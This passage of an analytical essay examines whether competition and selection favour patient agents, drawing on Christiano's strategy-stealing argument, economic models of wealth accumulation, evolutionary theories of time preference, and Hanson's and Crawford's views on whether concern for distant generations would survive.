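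Christiano's version rests on a different result, from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players, along with their actions, only swaps their shares. Taylor proved that, in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows how the other side chooses its actions.

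With a hundred players, 75 in one coalition and 25 in a rival one, k is 4. The larger coalition divides into three groups of 25, and each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the rival. All four groups are then playing the same strategy in a symmetric game, so each can expect a quarter of the total, and the larger coalition can expect three quarters. It doesn't have to know what makes the rival's strategy good, and its three groups don't have to coordinate.

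Smaller coalitions have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's examples, each player picks a number from 1 to k, and those who picked the most popular number divide the total. A majority can secretly agree to pick the same random number. Outsiders have only a 1 in k chance of guessing it, so if k is a million they get almost nothing. A minority can't do the same, because its number would never be the most popular.

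Christiano applies the theorem to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and on average they would end up with 99% of the influence. In a winner-take-all contest, for example, they would have a 99% chance of getting all of it.

Christiano gives separate reasons to think the real world resembles a symmetric game with a fixed prize, even though it isn't one. He argues that what is achievable in the very long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space sooner would bring more of those stars within reach, but he thinks a delay of decades hardly matters over millions of millennia. Barring extinction, then, the main thing people can change now is how much weight different preferences get, and much of that weight comes from resources. Strategies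 for gathering resources look easy to copy. An AI that serves human interests could run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account.

Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might get ahead by working mainly with people who share her values, but her rivals can do this equally well only if their values are just as common. A parliament's obscure rules might happen to help one set of values. Taylor also points out that the best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is. A miner in the desert who copies a successful fisherman's movements will not catch any fish. The copier has to work out a general method from the rival's behaviour, and Taylor leaves open how to do that.

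Christiano writes that there is no clean argument for the assumption and that it "isn't really true", but that it is a good enough approximation to reason from, provided people also study how it could fail. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and thinks the most important is that people might learn to build capable AI without learning how to give it the aims they want. In the discussion that followed, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that "goal" or "framework" might be a better word than "assumption", since Christiano really seemed to be proposing that people try to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the goal of making it true needed a better name.

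The post also considers an AI that is more patient than humans. If the AI puts all of its 1% into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's 1 unit competes with humans' 9.9, so it can expect about 9% of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage. The forest lovers' share likewise fell because of how many of them were impatient, and then stopped falling.

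### What has to be true

The claim that selection is neutral between values depends on four conditions, each of which later sections test.

Selection would favour patience and resources over particular values only if agents can plan. If they act on short-range drives, as Christiano thinks animals do, selection will favour drives that directly promote growth, and agents that want anything else will become a smaller share of the population.

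Patient altruists also need successors who share their values. If an altruist gathers resources for five hundred years and leaves them to an heir with different aims, the resources will serve the heir's aims instead. This kind of drift could replace the altruist's values even if altruism were never a competitive disadvantage.

For selection to favour no particular values, the ways of gaining influence must be open to agents with any values. If threatening to wreck the world is an effective way to bargain, an agent that doesn't mind wrecking it has a strategy that others can't safely copy. Even a slight advantage of this kind would add up if it lasted.

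Finally, agents must be able to postpone spending on what they care about without losing the chance to get it. Someone who wants a cathedral can invest now and build it a thousand years later, but someone who wants her own children to have a happy childhood has to spend the time and money while they are young.

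## Do patient agents end up owning almost everything?

Long before Christiano, economists discussed the claim that patient investors end up with most of the wealth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey calculated how much of its income a nation should save. On the last two pages, he considered who would own the savings if some families were more patient than others.

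### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey imagined families that live for ever, each discounting future enjoyment at its own constant rate. If a family's rate is below the rate of interest, it gains by waiting, so it saves and its spending rises every year. Families with rates above the rate of interest use up their capital and then borrow until they can only just pay the interest and stay alive.

The economy reaches equilibrium when thrifty families have no more enjoyment to gain and improvident families can't get any poorer. Ramsey concluded that society would then consist of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the greatest enjoyment anyone could have, which he assumed a finite income could buy. Suppose bliss costs 50 a year and subsistence costs 5. In a country of 100 families with a total income of 1,400, twenty families can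 live in bliss, and the other eighty get 5 each.

Ramsey described this resting point but did not prove that an economy would reach it. Half a century later, Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) proved a version of the conjecture for an economy already at rest. Becker assumed that no household can borrow, as Mitra and Sorger's *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) explains, and found exactly one state in which nothing changes. In that state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household spends exactly its wages.

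This happens because capital earns less as it becomes more plentiful. Suppose the most patient household discounts at 1% a year and the next at 1.5%. While capital earns more than 1%, the most patient household keeps adding to its capital, which pushes the return down. Once the return stays below 1.5%, the second household runs down its savings. The economy can settle only at a return of 1%, at which nobody else wants to hold any capital. Hayashi contrasts this with an economy with a fixed interest rate, where everyone patient enough to save at that rate gets steadily richer, so many families can thrive together.

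Whether an economy reaches Becker's resting point depends on how the model treats time. If households decide once per period, the economy can cycle forever or behave chaotically, and in one published example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that these complications disappear if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's paper. The most patient household then owns all the capital after a finite time.

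Even if the most patient households own all the capital, others can still consume. In Becker's model, impatient households keep their wages because nobody will lend to them. Mitra and Sorger contrast this with a 1982 result by Truman Bewley. In his model, people can borrow against future wages, and after a finite time everyone but the most patient consumes nothing. Wages would also protect the impatient much less in an economy like Hanson's, where competition among uploads pushes pay down towards subsistence.

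The assumption that families live forever matters even more. Ramsey also considered a case in which nobody cares about heirs. Each person starts work with no capital, saves for a while if the interest rate exceeds their discount rate, and spends all their savings before they die. Patient people still own more than impatient people of the same age, but patient people's share of wealth doesn't grow from one generation to the next because every generation starts with nothing.

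### Two investors

A simple case shows how fast a difference in patience can build up. Two investors earn the same return and have logarithmic utility, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same amount to their satisfaction. An extra dollar of spending adds about 1/c to the satisfaction of someone who already spends c dollars.

Let W be an investor's wealth, β her discount factor, and R the amount that a dollar becomes after a year. If she gives up a dollar of spending this year, she loses 1/c_0. Next year she has R more dollars, which are worth βR/c_1 to her today. She can't improve her plan when the loss equals the gain, so

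c_1 = βR × c_0.

The same reasoning applies every year, so in year t she spends (βR)^t × c_0. To pay for that she must set aside β^t × c_0 today, since each dollar will have grown to R^t by then. Her whole plan therefore costs

c_0 × (1 + β + β² + …) = c_0/(1 − β).

This has to equal W, so she spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth and saves a fraction β. A year later she has βRW. R cancels when we divide the first investor's wealth by the second's, so the ratio is multiplied by β_1/β_2 each year.

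Suppose the patient investor has a discount factor of 0.99, the impatient one has 0.97, and the patient one starts with 1% of their combined wealth. The ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the impatient one's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.0206, each year. After 100 years the patient investor has about 7% of the total. She passes 50% after about 225 years and has 99.6% after 500.

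Smaller differences in discount rates take much longer to matter. If the two rates differed by a hundredth of a percentage point, the patient investor would need about 46,000 years to go from owning 1% of the wealth to owning half. By Becker's result, she eventually owns everything however small the difference is, but that could take longer than any economy with stable property rights lasts.

Luck and skill can also outweigh patience. An impatient investor who earns about two percentage points more than a patient rival keeps up indefinitely, despite saving less. An investor can also grow richer while her share of total wealth falls. If both investors earn 5% a year, the impatient one ends the 500 years with 0.4% of the total but is over nine thousand times richer than when she started.

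### Beliefs, risk and growth

Real investors disagree about the future and differ in how much risk they will take. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which of these differences affect whether a trader survives, meaning that the trader's consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. They found that when markets are complete, so that people can insure against or bet on every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs decide who survives.

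It may seem surprising that attitudes to risk drop out. In complete markets, people trade until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. For two traders with the same beliefs, that implies

u_1′(c_1)/u_2′(c_2) = k × (β_2/β_1)^t,

where u′(c) is the worth of an extra unit of consumption to someone who consumes c, and k is a constant. If trader 1 is more patient, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Total resources are bounded, so trader 1 can never consume enough to make an extra unit worthless to her. The ratio can therefore reach zero only if an extra unit becomes enormously valuable to trader 2, which happens when he has almost nothing left. The argument works for cautious and reckless traders alike.

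Accurate beliefs can make up for impatience. Suppose the two investors bet each year on an event with a 50% chance of happening. With logarithmic utility, each puts a fraction of her savings on the event equal to the chance she gives it. The patient investor wrongly believes the chance is 60%, while her rival correctly believes it is 50%. In years when the event happens, the ratio of the patient investor's wealth to her rival's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and in other years it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Over one good year and one bad year, this fairly ordinary error lowers the ratio by 4%, which almost exactly cancels the gain from being two percentage points more patient.

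Blume and Easley also found that, other things being equal, markets favour traders who learn from evidence by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. They later showed that the survival conditions in their 2006 paper are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader who meets them can still disappear.

If markets are incomplete, these conclusions can fail, and what traders want can affect whether they survive. For example, if two farmers can't insure their crops, the one who fears a bad harvest more may build up a larger reserve, even if he is less patient, and that reserve may eventually make him richer. This is a problem for the claim that selection is neutral between values, because nobody can buy insurance against most of what might happen over a million years.

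Growth also matters, as the economist Hongjun Yan showed in 2008. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, and how much less depends on how quickly extra spending loses its worth to them. Let γ measure this. When someone's spending doubles, an extra dollar loses half its worth to her if γ is 1, but seven eighths of it if γ is 3. If there is no risk, an investor with discount rate ρ keeps pace with an economy growing at rate g only if the rate of interest is at least

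ρ + γg.

The agent who can keep up with the economy at the lowest interest rate ends up owning almost everything, because the others fall behind at that rate. Suppose that Anna has a discount rate of 1% and a γ of 3, while Ben has a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1. In an economy that doesn't grow, Anna needs an interest rate of 1% to keep up and Ben needs 3%, so Anna ends up owning almost everything. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, Anna needs 7% and Ben needs 5%, so Ben does, although he is less patient.

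Ben wins because extra resources stay useful to him as he gets richer. Whether they do can depend on his ultimate goals, so selection in a growing economy isn't quite neutral between values. It would tend to favour someone who wants as many churches as possible over someone who wants one church kept in good repair. If growth eventually stops, the term γg disappears and patience again determines who wins.

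New arrivals can also stop the most patient agents from owning everything. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* models an economy that new agents keep entering without any capital. Equipping them requires more capital, which existing owners will accumulate only if the return exceeds their discount rates. That higher return can be enough to make less patient agents save too. The economy then settles into either Ramsey's outcome, in which only the most patient own capital, or one in which others keep some of it.

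### Why people discount the future

The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that natural selection should produce considerable impatience in a species that reproduces sexually. This could explain why people are still quite impatient, with some queuing all night to buy a new book, when selection for patience might have removed such behaviour long ago.

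His calculation starts with a mother who can either use some resources to improve her own chance of survival or invest them for her daughter. The daughter will receive the proceeds one generation later, when she is as old as her mother is now. Because the two are compared at the same age, the same improvement in survival should give either of them about the same number of future children. But a rare gene in the mother has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter, so a gene that makes mothers invest will spread only if the investment at least doubles in a generation.

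Population growth raises the bar further, because a child born into a larger population carries a smaller share of its genes. If the population grows at rate p, a generation lasts T years, and i is the yearly return at which selection is indifferent, then

e^(iT) = 2 × e^(pT), so i = (ln 2)/T + p.

Rogers took T to be 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and p to be about zero, since the human population hardly grew for most of prehistory. This gives 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4% a year. At that rate, help for a single descendant five hundred years from now counts for about 1/160,000 as much as the same help today.

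The rate should also vary with age. Rogers estimated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away at about 6% a year and one 20 years away at an average of 3.2% a year, so she would value the later benefit at about half its size. For delays of more than fifty years, he expected people of every age to discount at roughly 2% a year.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accepted this general approach but showed that the 2% figure doesn't follow. One of their objections is that no single interest rate can leave mothers of different ages indifferent. A woman who has a daughter at 20 waits twenty years for the daughter to reach that age, and a woman who has one at 30 waits thirty. An investment must earn about 3.5% a year to double in twenty years, but only 2.3% to double in thirty. Most mothers will therefore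 either make no investment of this kind or invest as much as they can.

Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers valued all newborn children alike. If mothers save different amounts at different ages, some children start life with more resources than their siblings and will probably leave more descendants. Robson and Szentes built an example in which people live for at most three periods and receive all their resources at age two. Mothers in this example save for their children, but the children are younger than their mothers when they use the savings. The return that balances the mother's interests against the child's then depends on how much resources improve survival at each age, as well as on the halving of relatedness. So Rogers found a real source of impatience, but his formula doesn't measure how strong it is.

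Selection also favours impatience because people die. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) begins with a population in which each person's risks are independent of others'. Selection then favours people who discount the future at the population growth rate plus the death rate. If the population grows by 0.5% a year and 2% of people die each year, the favoured discount rate is about 2.5% a year.

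Risks that strike everybody at once push the discount rate above that sum. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives the extreme example of a population that each year either doubles or dies out. If the two are equally likely, the expected size of the population never changes. But a population that survives has doubled every year, so a child born next year will be only half as large a share of it as a child born now. Selection therefore favours people who discount as if the population always doubled. Robson and Samuelson found that shared risks can also raise discount rates in less extreme cases, and can make the rate vary with the length of the delay.

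### Heirs who are copies

The halving in Rogers's formula comes from sex, since a daughter gets only half her genes from her mother. An agent that reproduced by copying itself would pass on everything. Rogers's more general formula is

i = −(ln r)/T + p,

where r is the relatedness between the agent and its heir. For a daughter, r is 1/2 and −ln r is ln 2. For an exact copy, r is 1 and the first term is zero, so only population growth remains. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* reaches a similar result for a population with one sex, in which the rate of interest equals the rate of population growth.

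Robson and Szentes's objections make Rogers's 2.4% unreliable, but they don't affect this point much, because any discounting that comes from heirs sharing only some of an agent's genes disappears when an heir shares them all. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) compares sexual and asexual reproduction. In asexual reproduction, offspring inherit their parent's type unchanged, and the type that grows fastest survives.

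Copying would not make agents patient straight away. While the number of uploads doubles every day, a copy made tomorrow is worth half as much to its lineage as a copy made today, so selection favours agents that copy themselves quickly. This rapid copying is still a form of investment and has little to do with spending on pleasure. As resources run short and growth slows, p falls, and the discount rate falls with it.

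The risk of death might also be less of a reason for agents with many copies to discount the future. A person who saves for her old age may die before she can spend the money, but if one of a thousand copies is destroyed, the others can still use its savings for the same ends. Disasters that could hit all the copies at once would still be a reason to discount.

Selection for patience also doesn't favour unlimited saving. According to Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart were among the first to ask what attitude to later generations should evolve. They concluded that selection favours the "golden rule" level of saving, which allows the highest consumption that can continue generation after generation. A family that saved more would spend so much on maintaining its capital that it would have less to live on and could support fewer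 descendants.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. He blames today's short views on collective action problems. For example, he says each child gets only half as much of our attention because it shares only half our genes. He also expects people with longer views to have less freedom. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can spend them making art and falling in love, without working or even eating, but someone who cares about the next decade has to compete for jobs and maintain friendships. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but is much less likely to survive for decades.

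If Hanson is right about this, the constraints on patient planners would leave them less room to act on their tastes, which supports Christiano's claim that they behave alike while they compete. But Hanson thinks most people who say they take long views debate what they want and assume that someone will be able to control competition, when they should be working out how to win it.

Patience can be a weakness when people use threats. A person who cares more about the future has more to fear from future punishment, so others can get more out of her by threatening it. *Evolution of Impatience* describes a game between two populations, farmers and sheriffs, in which selection favours patience in one and impatience in the other. In most earlier models, people decide alone, and waiting has no drawback except the delay. It is unclear how often vulnerability to threats outweighs the benefits of saving.

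### Evidence from Denmark and from harvests

The best direct evidence that patient people accumulate more wealth comes from Denmark. For *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues had about 3,600 middle-aged Danes choose between sums paid sooner and larger sums paid later, with real money at stake. The researchers then matched these choices with official records of each person's wealth from 2001 to 2015.

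Epper and colleagues divided the participants into three equal groups by patience and ranked everyone by wealth against people of the same age. Throughout the fifteen years, the most patient group ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient. The gap in average wealth was 215,000 kroner (about $33,000), roughly half the median Dane's wealth. Patience predicted people's wealth rank as well as education did, and about half as well as their parents' wealth did.

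About three quarters of the association remained when the researchers controlled for 70 characteristics, such as education and parents' wealth, that could also explain the gap. The association almost vanished among people with very little cash or savings. This fits the theory, because someone who has spent everything and can't borrow can't become poorer through impatience.

Wealth might instead make people patient, since a rich person can more easily afford to wait. To test this, the team used a survey that had asked 2,548 people about their attitudes to time when they were 18 to 21. Those who seemed patient then were wealthier some thirty years later. The survey measured patience only crudely, but people's wealth in middle age can't have influenced the answers they gave in youth.

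A gap of 6 or 7 percentiles is far from owning almost everything, but the Danish data cover only part of one lifetime, while the two investors needed two centuries to change places. The study also fits Ramsey's case without heirs at least as well as his case with immortal families, because patient people in its model save more when young to spend more when old, and the model includes no children. Their advantage would build up over centuries only if they left their wealth to heirs who were also patient, which the study doesn't test.

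Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, looked for selection over many generations. They argue that where crops yielded more, farmers who were willing to wait for a harvest had more food and so more surviving children. In their model, a person can live off the land as it is and get an income of R_0 in each of two periods, or plant crops, live on 1 in the first period and get R_1 in the second. Planting is worthwhile for anyone whose discount factor is above

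(ln R_0)/(ln R_1 − ln R_0).

If R_0 is 2 and R_1 is 8, the threshold is 0.5. People have children in proportion to their second-period income, so those who plant have four times as many as those who don't. Children tend to inherit their parents' patience, and experiencing a good harvest makes the parents more patient too. Both effects are larger where yields are higher.

To test the theory, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories each area of about 100 square kilometres could produce with traditional, rain-fed farming. They used potential yields because actual yields might depend on how patient the farmers were. They then compared each country's potential yield with its score on an index of long-term orientation. After they allowed for geography, continent and how long ago farming began in each country, a country whose potential yield was one standard deviation higher scored about half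 a standard deviation higher.

Patient people might have moved to fertile land, or fertile regions might differ in some other way. Galor and Özak addressed this using the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500. A new crop raised a region's potential yield only if it yielded more than the best crop already there, and that had little to do with the inhabitants' character. Regions that gained more from the new crops also became more oriented to the long term. Children of migrants were also more oriented to the long term if their parents came from higher-yielding countries, even though the children had grown up elsewhere.

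They also found that crop yields had little effect on measures of trust, individualism, tolerance or willingness to cooperate. This is what we would expect if high yields rewarded patience regardless of people's other values. But it is weak evidence that selection favours patience over particular values, because an environment can reward patience without being neutral in every other way. The researchers also can't separate selection from learning. Farmers who saw the benefits of waiting may have taught their children to wait, so long-term orientation could have spread without patient families having more children than impatient ones.

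The model applies to a Malthusian world, in which people with more resources raise more children. In rich countries that link has weakened or reversed, so a patient family there may grow richer over generations while its share of the population shrinks.

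## Would concern for distant generations survive?

If selection does favour patience, whether anyone would look after people living thousands of years from now depends on what the patient agents want from the future.

### What patient people want

People use the word "patience" for at least three attitudes. A man who saves for forty years so that he can retire in comfort values his own later consumption nearly as much as his present consumption. A woman who leaves her money to whoever is poor in the year 2500 cares how distant people live. A man who raises twelve children and urges each of them to raise twelve more wants many descendants for their own sake. All three people give something up now for something later, but a person can have any one of these attitudes without the others. The saver may not care what happens after his death, and the woman may have no children.

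Most of the evidence that patience is an advantage concerns people's own prospects or their families'. The Danish experiment offered people money for themselves. Rogers compared a mother's prospects with her daughter's to estimate that people should discount the future at about 2% a year. Robson and Samuelson calculated how heavily an agent should weigh its own later survival and reproduction if its type is to spread. None of this shows whether selection favours caring about strangers.

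In Hansson and Stuart's model, selection rewards a family for looking after its own line. Collins explains that the saving rule selection favours in the model requires people to weigh no generation less than any other, which he describes as strong concern about future generations. But a family that saved just as carefully for everybody's descendants would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals.

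Concern for kin also fades quickly with distance. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* considers whether declining family relatedness could justify giving later generations less weight. Relatedness halves with each generation, so a descendant ten generations on has about a thousandth of her ancestor's genes. Someone whose concern matched relatedness exactly would give that descendant about a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, and would give the descendant's unrelated contemporaries none. Impartial concern would give them all full weight.

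Agents can behave patiently without thinking about the future. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether evolutionary pressures will change our descendants' values. In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, he told a sceptical reader that agents' choices need only end up favouring later payoffs. Children spend most of their time learning things that will pay off years later, and few do it out of concern for the future.

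Selection favours each attitude only as far as it makes agents invest, and agents with different attitudes stop investing at different points. The saver stops when he retires. The woman's fund stops in 2500, when it gives its money to strangers. The man who wants descendants never has to stop, because selection favours those who leave more descendants. He does have to aim for descendants in the long run, since a parent who has more children than he can provide for may end up with fewer great-grandchildren. But if he plans well, he has an advantage over the other two that doesn't come from a lower discount rate.

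### Christiano's forecast

Christiano expects concern for the distant future to win out and narrow self-interest to fade. Crawford points out that this claim is about preferences more than people, since one person can have both kinds of preference. A man may want a bigger house next year and also want his country to be free in five hundred years. If Christiano is right, the man's wish for a free country may have some influence on the distant future, but his wish for a bigger house will have little.

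Christiano expects that once near-term interests drop out, what remains will look much like people's stated moral views. He thinks people would disagree less widely about moral questions after reflection. He guesses that, with successful bargaining, a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse.

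The comparison makes sense because Christiano thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. A future 10 times worse is therefore as good to him as a world with a tenth as many happy people. This could happen, for example, if a tenth of all resources went to things he cares about and the rest to things he considers worthless.

He also suspects that altruists would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure those people enjoy their lives. The result might be a universe of machines that experience nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy. This claim is about who would produce the value, so it doesn't support the factor of 10. If altruists had only 1% of resources and nobody else produced anything of value, the future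 would be about 100 times worse than Christiano's ideal.

Christiano's evidence for his guess is thin. He calls it an empirical question that he isn't well equipped to answer, and says his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. The people who care most about the distant future might instead be founders of dynasties, churches or nations. Crawford suggests surveying people's values and wealth to estimate how much influence different groups have now. To test Christiano's guess, the survey would also have to measure how far ahead people plan.

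The guess also partly reflects Christiano's tolerance. He cares more about the parts of his values that come from being human than about the parts that come from his childhood, and he feels some obligation to support his peers' values in return for their support. Someone without these attitudes might judge the same future much more harshly.

### Hanson's forecast

Hanson gave a rival answer in *On Evolved Values* (2021), arguing that evolution selects for creatures whose behavior leaves them more descendants in the long run. In the environments where they evolved, such creatures act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans do so because of a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly.

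A mix of desires can lead to fewer descendants when conditions change, as it did when contraception separated sex from having children. An agent that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in conditions none of its ancestors had faced. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know "directly and abstractly" that they want more descendants. He finds this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

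He thinks the prediction holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under almost any social system. If mobs punish everyone who breaks their rules, selection favours people who please mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who gain influence over the government. People would try to please mobs or gain influence in order to have more descendants. The same would be true if whole communities reproduced as units.

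Hanson's argument about altruism bears most directly on distant generations. Suppose someone builds a useful bridge that only she pays for, but her rivals benefit from it as much as she does. If building it leaves her with fewer long-run descendants than her rivals, and also hurts the spread of the ideas that led her to build it, people like her will become rarer and fewer bridges will be built. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. A fund for poor people in the year 2500 has the same problem, unless the people it helps go on to support similar funds.

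Christiano could accept much of this. While the competition lasted, his altruist wouldn't build the bridge either, unless it brought a return. Both he and Hanson expect agents to think abstractly about the distant future and invest for it. They disagree about whether those agents will value descendants for their own sake or only as a means to something else, and selection can't favour either motive while both lead to the same behaviour. Hanson argues that a simple, explicit goal works best in changing conditions, but this doesn't show that selection would favour valuing descendants for their own sake, because "gather resources now and make people happy later" is also fairly simple. The altruist needs one more step of reasoning, which is almost no extra work for a capable planner.

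Whether concern for distant generations survives also depends on who counts as a descendant. A reader of Hanson's later post *More On Evolved Values* pointed out that nobody would be happy to have a million children who were mindless frogs. An altruist might count only successors who share her altruism. She would then want descendants, as Hanson predicts, and her concern for distant people would survive as long as those descendants did. But selection also acts on ideas about who counts as a descendant. A lineage that accepts any prosperous successor as its own can drop any trait that slows it down, while the altruist's lineage has to keep its altruism even if that slows it down.

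In the same post, Hanson partly changed his mind. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. An agent may know at some level that it wants long-term influence and still profess other values to show who its allies are. Different coalitions would profess different values, so Hanson now expects the values of highly evolved agents to be closer to ours than he had thought.

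This helps distant generations only if agents act on what they profess. Hanson notes that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less it can depart from its professed values without being accused of hypocrisy. If future minds can inspect one another directly, as Bostrom suggested, an agent that professes concern for distant people may have to spend resources on them. The concern would then have real effects, but it would last only while the allies it attracted were worth more to the agent than those resources.

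Agents who wanted only descendants would still do something for distant generations. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson expects competition to produce longer views, which he calls a very good thing because today's short views put a vast future at risk. Agents who want descendants have as much reason as any altruist to prevent a war that would kill everyone. They would try to make sure that distant people existed, but would care about those people's happiness only if it made them more successful.

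### When would the altruists spend?

Altruists can match agents who want only descendants for as long as they save. But they are saving in order to help people eventually, and even very modest spending puts them behind. Suppose that two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 0.1% of its wealth each year on the welfare of people who will never repay it. The spender's wealth, as a fraction of its rival's, shrinks by a factor of 0.999 each year, so after t years its share of the total is

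0.999^t/(1 + 0.999^t).

The share falls from a half to about 27% after 1,000 years, and to about 0.005% after 10,000. If the altruist postpones all spending, it keeps its half. Spending less only makes the decline slower:

| Spent on welfare each year | Share after 1,000 years | Share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% of wealth | 47.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% of wealth | 27% | 0.005% |
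| 1% of wealth | 0.004% | almost 0% |

Postponing spending is useful only if it eventually becomes safe to spend. One way it could become safe is if holdings become secure. A woman who owns a farm in a country with reliable courts can give away the whole surplus every year and still own the same farm after a thousand years. If her neighbours reinvest and become a million times richer, her share of the country's wealth falls to almost nothing, but the farm feeds as many people as before. Without courts, her neighbours could take the farm. She would have to spend more and more on guards as they grew richer, and eventually she couldn't afford enough.

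Competition could also end. If every star has an owner, no owner can take another's, and technology has stopped improving, then further saving earns nothing, so an agent that keeps saving has no advantage over one that spends. But competition would continue if savings could still buy effective weapons.

Altruists can't be sure they will reach such a time with their wealth intact. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their holdings become permanently secure and a 1 in 4,000 chance that they lose everything. Security is four times as likely to come first, so they have an 80% chance of ever spending what they saved. If security is impossible, they have no chance, however large their share becomes.

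Waiting also leaves some people without help. If people are still competing in 2500, the woman's fund must either spend its money on the people it was meant for and fall behind, or keep the money and not help them. Someone who cares about distant people in general can wait longer, but she has to accept that she will do very little for the generations who live during the competition.

Even without rivals, an agent that cares equally about every generation may find it hard to stop saving. At a return of 2% a year, a dollar becomes about $7 after a century and about $400 million after a thousand years. Whenever the agent considers spending, it could help more people by waiting another year, yet if it always waits, it helps nobody. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Physical limits mean that returns can't stay at 2% forever, and once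 they reach zero, the agent has nothing to gain by waiting. But if it has competitors, it may still need to keep its savings for protection long after they stop earning a return.

Endless competition would therefore favour altruists who never spend. Imagine three groups with equal wealth and the same concern for distant people, who disagree only about when it is safe to start spending 0.1% of their wealth a year. One starts after 1,000 years, another after 5,000, and the third keeps waiting. After 10,000 years, the group still waiting holds more than 99% of their combined wealth. The group that started after 5,000 years has less than 1%, and the group that started after 1,000 has about 0.01%.

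The winners still care about distant people, but nobody has benefited from their concern. If their successors' aims drifted toward growth for its own sake, those successors would be no less competitive, so selection would not reverse the drift. If the competition never ends, Christiano could be right that concern for distant generations survives, and the world could still look the way Hanson predicts.

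### Fanatics, caution and luck

Crawford wrote his critique of Christiano at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing very large-scale suffering. He argues that we are deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, meaning that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on it, but he doesn't argue that it will be bad.

Crawford considers two reasons to think that Christiano's allies would spread faster than fanatics who care just as much about the future. The first is that the allies' outlook is more appealing, since many people like the idea of thinking carefully about how to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He replies that this may be true in peaceful and prosperous times, but that fanatical movements, such as Nazism in the 1930s and Maoism in the 1960s, have often spread rapidly when people were frightened or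 wanted to belong to a strong group. The second reason is that Christiano's allies are generally closer to the forefront of technology. Crawford replies that fanatics may catch up, and that they would hesitate less to use new technology in radical ways.

These examples show that fanatical movements can grow quickly, but not that they can sustain that growth. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years. Crawford himself gives an example in which short bursts of fast growth aren't enough. Christiano's allies begin with 5% of the population and always grow at a rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups begin with 9.5% each and take turns growing at 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the allies, but each averages only 0.92 over a full round, so the allies come to outnumber them.

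A short burst could still decide the outcome if it put a group in power when that group could fix its values permanently. Crawford considers the reply that Christiano's allies might fix their own values before fanatics outnumber them. He objects that someone else might fix their values first, and that the allies might choose values that turn out badly.

Influence also depends on more than numbers. Crawford grants that Christiano's allies may have more influence per person, because they have more accurate beliefs and are more willing to compromise. But fanatics are more likely to seize power ruthlessly and silence people who disagree, so even a small group of them could be very dangerous.

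Crawford's other objection is that people with short-term aims can change the distant future without trying to, for example when a politician reshapes institutions for his own benefit. They may be more willing to take drastic action than altruists who think about the long term. Those altruists have more reason to worry about very large harms, are more aware that their plans could go wrong, and are less sure that they would endorse their present values after more thought.

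This is a good reason to doubt that the people who care most about the future will control it, but a weaker objection to the claim that selection favours patience. A politician who changes the world by accident doesn't usually make later politicians more likely to share his aims, so his influence doesn't compound the way savings do. Caution is a more serious problem for Christiano, because it could slow altruists down year after year. He could answer that a capable altruist will take risks when falling behind would be worse. That answer works when the risk is losing money, but not when the only way to keep up is to do something that might ruin the future she wants to protect.

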